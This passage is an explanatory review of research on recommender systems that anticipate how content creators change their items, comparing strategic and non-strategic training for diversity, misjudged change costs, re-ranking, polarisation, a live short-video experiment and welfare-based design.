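When alpha is 2, owners move in much smaller steps. A restaurant at right angles to its target turns only 14 degrees in a round. Diversity now rises at first under every method, but the rise is temporary for accuracy-only training, with or without MMR. Under the 0.9 target, the non-strategic method eventually reaches the same diversity as the strategic method, but much more slowly. Eilat and Rosenfeld attribute the non-strategic method's success to the small steps, which keep next round's restaurants so similar to the current ones that rewarding current diversity also rewards future diversity to some extent.

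Eilat and Rosenfeld's next experiment compares diversity after ten rounds across several NDCG targets and a range of values for alpha, the cost of changing an item. They report that the gap between the two methods grows as alpha grows, which is hard to reconcile with the methods ending up level at an alpha of 2 under the 0.9 target. A shrinking gap would fit the mechanism better, because the two objectives become nearly identical when items barely change. The evidence for anticipating creators' responses is therefore clearest when alpha is low, while at high alpha the better supported finding is that it produces diversity sooner. At every alpha tested, training only for accuracy ended with less diversity than recommending ten candidates at random.

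To check whether the results depend on measuring diversity with cosines, Eilat and Rosenfeld repeated the experiment with an entropy-based measure, which captures how widely each feature varies across a list. The strategic method still did better than the non-strategic one, though by a smaller margin. Training on cosines produced as much entropy-based diversity as training on entropy, but training on entropy raised cosine diversity less than training on cosines did. Even so, anticipating the owners' responses made more difference than training on the same measure used for evaluation.

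## Would steering creators this way work on a real platform?

In the Yelp experiment, the strategic method predicted the owners' responses perfectly because the simulated owners followed the same formula the method used in training. A real platform would have to guess how hard it is for creators to change their content and what they are trying to gain. Its users' tastes would also shift along with the content.

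### Misjudging creators' costs

Eilat and Rosenfeld tested what happens when the platform is wrong about alpha, the cost of changing an item. In every round, they trained the recommender with one value while the simulated owners acted on another, so that the effects of the mismatch could build up. When the true alpha was 1, training with any value from 0.6 to 1.4 produced almost as much diversity as training with the correct one. When training assumed an alpha of 0.5 and the true value was 0.1, diversity was much lower.

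The best-response formula suggests why. At an alpha of 1, an item at right angles to its target turns 27 degrees toward it. A platform that assumed an alpha of 0.6 would expect 40 degrees, and one that assumed 1.4 would expect 20. At an alpha of 0.1, the item turns 79 degrees, but a platform that assumed 0.5 would expect only 45.

An error that large can reverse the intended effect. Suppose the pizzeria and the noodle bar have the same audience and start 10 degrees on either side of straight up, and the recommender gives them a target pointing straight down. If alpha is 0.5, each turns halfway to the target, and they end up 170 degrees apart. If alpha is 0.1, both turn almost all the way and end up 5 degrees apart, closer than the 20 degrees they started with. A platform that assumed 0.5 when the true value was 0.1 might choose this target to separate the restaurants, but it would make them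 more alike.

Assuming too low an alpha in training seems to do little harm. When Eilat and Rosenfeld kept the true alpha fixed, low guesses did about as well as the correct value. They also report that diversity improved when the assumed alpha was too low, and they suggest that excess caution may help. But that comparison kept the assumed alpha at 0.5 and raised the true one, and in their main experiment diversity rose with the true alpha under every method, so the higher true alpha may explain the improvement.

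A platform could correct a wrong alpha after one round by comparing each item's old and new positions with the target it had set and calculating alpha from the angle the item turned. Errors that vary by feature or owner would be harder to correct. A restaurant can lower its prices more easily than it can change its cuisine, and a large chain may find both easier than a family business does. The appendix test covers only an error in a single alpha that applies to every owner and every feature.

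The formula also assumes that creators know exactly which direction will raise their score. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) make a weaker assumption, that creators try a small change in a random direction and keep it if it raises their payoff. The researchers argue that real creators cannot see how tastes are distributed across users, and that expertise ties creators to the kind of content they already make. In Eilat and Rosenfeld's model, not knowing the best direction would mostly slow creators down, since each creator's payoff has a single peak that trial and error would eventually find. It matters more when creators compete, because they can then get stuck.

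### Do creators respond to scores or to rankings?

Creators in Eilat and Rosenfeld's model gain from a high average score whether or not their item reaches anyone's top ten. MMR reorders the list after the recommender has calculated the scores, so it cannot affect what these creators do. The Yelp comparison therefore measures only how much variety MMR can add when restaurants are becoming more alike. MMR does poorly partly because of what the model assumes creators want. If restaurant owners cared about how many people saw their restaurant, an owner whose restaurant MMR kept dropping as a near-duplicate would have a reason to make it different.

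Creators probably care about being seen, partly because sponsors pay for reach. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a projection that US social media creators will get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content and about 24% from platforms' own payments. It also cites a study of Reddit by Srinivasan (2024), which found that anonymous creators respond strongly to attention even where they have little money or reputation to gain.

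Search engines provide more direct evidence, because people have long rewritten web pages to rank higher. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) organised competitions in which students wrote documents for a search query and revised them after seeing the rankings. The researchers tried to steer the students towards a chosen subtopic, such as the country's flag rather than tourist activities for the query "barbados". In some competitions they put a document of their own at the top of the ranking, whatever its score. In others they changed the scoring function to favour the subtopic. Both techniques worked. Placing suitable documents at the top also led students to write shorter documents, use fewer of the query's words, and even write text that did not answer the query.

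These competitions support Eilat and Rosenfeld's basic premise, since real people changed their work in a direction the ranking's designers chose. The experiments with an altered scoring function come closest to their proposal, but they steered all the students to the same place, which is easier than steering them apart. The other technique relies on imitation. Authors who do not know how a search engine scores documents tend to copy whatever ranks highly, while the creators in Eilat and Rosenfeld's model never copy anyone. If real creators do copy, giving them different targets may separate them less than the formula predicts.

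*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Mordo and colleagues found less imitation of top-ranked documents when the search engine diversified its results. The 2026 paper examines whether authors would eventually stop changing their documents under such rankings. In its model, a query can have several meanings, and an author's gain depends on how much their document adds for users at its place in the ranking. The paper analyses two ways to diversify: xQuAD, which favours documents that cover meanings the higher-ranked documents cover badly, and xMMR, a variant of MMR that favours documents unlike those above them.

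Under xQuAD, authors may all write the same thing. Suppose documents lie on a line from 0 to 1, and half the users want 0 and half want 1. Reinman and colleagues' similarity score is one minus the squared distance, so a document at 0.5 scores 0.75 with both groups, while a document at 0 averages 0.5. The first author therefore does best at 0.5, which leaves a quarter of each group's need uncovered. Because the remaining needs are equal, 0.5 is also the second author's best choice. Reinman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the meanings users want are spread symmetrically around their average.

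Under xMMR, an author who copies a higher-ranked document gains nothing. In the same example, with the first document at 0.5, a second document at 0.5 earns 0 and one at 0 earns about 0.03. Any stable outcome must therefore contain different documents. A stable outcome always exists with two authors, but with three there may be none, so that some author always has a reason to rewrite. Reinman and colleagues restore stability by scoring each document on the value it would add for the user in the next free place. The xMMR version of this rule always has a stable outcome in which the documents differ.

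MMR-style re-ranking can therefore give creators a reason to differ, a possibility that Eilat and Rosenfeld's model excludes by assumption. That does not make it better than the strategic method, and Reinman and colleagues assume that creators know the ranking function and compete over a single query. A fairer comparison would let simulated creators respond to how often users see their items. The strategic method would then no longer predict their responses perfectly, because a creator already in first place on every list would gain nothing from a higher score.

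### When users change too

Eilat and Rosenfeld keep users' true tastes fixed. In the model of Lin and colleagues, users move towards recommended content they like and away from content they dislike, while creators adapt to the users who see their work. That model collapses into at most two clusters when every creator can reach every user.

Rewarding diversity did not prevent the collapse in Lin and colleagues' simulations, which were based on the MovieLens film ratings. Items got a bonus for being unlike those the user had recently seen. A larger bonus left creators further apart on average, but it also pushed the system closer to two opposed camps. The researchers suggest that the average distance rose because the camps became more equal in size, even though there were only two kinds of content.

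Limiting recommendations to each user's *k* most relevant creators worked better. Lin and colleagues measure polarisation by the average absolute cosine between creators, which is 1 when all creators are alike or split into two opposite groups. In a simulation with 50 creators, this measure was 1.00 when users could see all of them, 0.50 with a limit of ten, and 0.27 with a limit of one. But with a limit of ten, the content recommended to any one user was almost identical, even though the platform as a whole was more varied. Eilat and Rosenfeld would count this as a failure, because they measure diversity within each user's list.

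Lin and colleagues did not test the strategic method. Their bonus rewards variety among current items, as the non-strategic method does, and their proof of collapse requires every creator to have some chance of reaching every user, a condition that fixed candidate lists break. Their results therefore do not show that the strategic method would polarise a platform, but they raise the possibility that its diversity measure would miss polarisation if it happened.

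### Two camps can look as diverse as an even spread

For vectors of length one, Eilat and Rosenfeld's diversity formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{div}_{@k}=\frac{k^2-\|x_1+\cdots+x_k\|^2}{k(k-1)}$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the items in the user's top *k*. The measure depends only on the length of the items' sum, so any set of items that cancel one another out gets the maximum.

The diversity measure can give the same score to a list with two kinds of content and a list with four. If two of a list's four items point east and two point west, their sum is zero and the diversity is 16/12, or 4/3. If the four items point north, east, south and west, the sum and the diversity are the same. Training that rewards this measure therefore doesn't favour either list over the other. Lin and colleagues' polarisation measure does distinguish them, giving 1 for the first list and 0.5 for the second.

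Eilat and Rosenfeld's entropy-based measure has the same problem. It fits a distribution to each feature using only the mean and variance of that feature's values. If half the items have a value of 0.21 and half have 0.79, the mean and variance are about the same as for values spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the measure gives both cases about the same score. The doubling of diversity on Yelp could therefore reflect many kinds of restaurant or a few opposed ones, and we can't tell which from either measure.

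The weakness is in the diversity measure, which a platform could replace. Training only requires a measure that responds smoothly to small changes in the items, and Lin and colleagues' measure does so almost everywhere. Instead of rewarding the average distance between items in the anticipated list, a platform could penalize their average absolute cosine similarity. It is an open question whether this would work as well alongside an accuracy requirement.

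### From simulations to a live test

In *Performative Debias with Fair-exposure Optimization Driven by Strategic Agents in Recommender Systems*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reused the best-response formula and look-ahead training for a different goal, getting less popular items recommended more often. In tests on Yelp restaurants in Vancouver and laptops from an online shop, their recommender showed less popular items more often and the most popular ones less often after several rounds. When this goal had a large weight, look-ahead training always did better on their fairness measure than training on current items, and in some settings its NDCG was also higher.

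This shows that the technique can serve other goals, but it adds little evidence about real creators, because Xiang and colleagues simulate them with the same formula. Their results are also hard to apply to a real platform for two reasons. First, their fairness term measures how unequal in relevance the items on a user's list are, not how much exposure items get. Training tries to increase that inequality, on the reasoning that less popular items tend to be less relevant, so a list could score well by including items the user would dislike. Second, training uses a simulator to find out how relevant the altered items will be before anyone has made them, and a real platform would not have that information.

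Yao and colleagues went further and ran a live experiment. They worry that competing creators will crowd around popular tastes. In their illustration, five creators serve five users, one in the middle and four around the edge. Without intervention, two creators settle on the middle user and another sits between two edge users, serving both badly. Halving what creators earn from the middle user makes them spread out. In general, the platform gives more weight to users whom current content serves badly, so that creators gain more by serving them.

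The experiment ran for three weeks on a large short-video platform that the paper does not name. The treatment and control groups each contained 3% of the platform's creators and 3% of its users, and users saw only videos by creators in their own group. Otherwise, a creator whose videos reached both groups would have been responding to a mixture of the two systems. Every day, the researchers raised the weight of user groups whose rate of likes per view had fallen relative to other groups'. The weights determined which new videos a user could receive. Normally, only the most relevant 1% of new videos qualified for a given user, but up to 90% did for users in the groups with the highest weights.

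| Outcome | Change relative to control |
|---|---|
| Likes per view | +1.13% |
| Views of new videos | +0.76% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators with over 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Other daily active creators | +0.06% |

The gains for users were statistically significant, and likes per view rose more in the smaller user groups than in the five largest. Yao and colleagues take the results as a sign that many creators made content better suited to niche audiences, but they report no direct measure of how the videos changed. The treatment itself let more new videos through to some users, so people could have watched more topics even if creators changed nothing. Yao and colleagues also point to a correlation of 0.2 between how much the platform shows a topic and how much creators make on it. This correlation is weak, and it could equally arise because a platform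 shows more of whatever creators make more of.

They doubt that three weeks was long enough for most creators to respond. Among the more popular creators, the change in daily activity went from −0.2% in the first week to +0.24% in the second and +0.48% in the third, which suggests that a longer test might have found a larger effect. The intervention also differed from Eilat and Rosenfeld's because it changed which videos reached users without changing the relevance model. The same design could still test Eilat and Rosenfeld's method if one group got a model trained to anticipate creators' responses, the other got the usual model, and the researchers compared the content itself after several months.

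### Who chooses the direction?

If the method did work, the platform would decide how creators change their content. Eilat and Rosenfeld connect this ability to performative power, a measure that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed in 2022. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that a platform can cause by changing its algorithm.

In Eilat and Rosenfeld's model, the best-response formula limits how far the platform can turn a single item. If alpha is below 0.5, the platform can turn the item to any direction in one round by choosing the right target. If alpha is 1, it can turn the item at most 30 degrees, and if alpha is 2, the limit is about 14 degrees. The platform has less power over all the items together, because they share users and the rankings have to stay accurate. Its power is greatest when alpha is low and items are easy to change, which is also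 when a wrong guess about alpha does the most damage.

The same mathematics can be used to steer creators toward goals other than diversity. Xiang and colleagues changed the goal by replacing one term, and Goren and colleagues steered students into writing irrelevant documents. Chen and colleagues model a platform that earns its money from advertising and controls how much attention creators get. In their model, creators cannot change topic, but they work harder when more people see their content. The platform sometimes shows viewers content they would rather skip, because the extra exposure motivates its creator. If the platform knew everyone's tastes and abilities, it would choose the same content as a planner who cared only about viewers, since it could turn all the viewers' enjoyment into advertising revenue. Without that information, it chooses differently, and niche topics become harder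 to sustain. Some may disappear.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that designers should state whose benefit a system is meant to increase and build that into training. Nir Rosenfeld is also a co-author of *Performative Recommendation*. Their basic formula averages the benefit to each person, multiplied by a weight that someone has to choose:

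$$\text{welfare}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $u$ is the benefit that a person with features $x$ and outcome $y$ gets from the policy $\pi$, and $w(x)$ is that person's weight. A system that maximises average accuracy weights everyone equally, which is also a choice about how to distribute benefits. Rosenfeld and Xu want a "social planner" to set the weights. This could be the platform's management or a government, and they acknowledge that a platform seeking profit may have other goals.

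In these terms, the strategic method weights all users equally and gives creators no weight. Alpha affects how much an owner will change, but the training objective does not count what the owner spends on a new menu or a quieter room. Doubling diversity would score the same whether it took every restaurant reopening each round or a few small changes. A platform would have to know those costs to count them, and so far alpha is a number Eilat and Rosenfeld chose for a simulation. Rosenfeld and Xu describe research on strategic and performative learning as still mostly theoretical, despite its potential for realistic applications.
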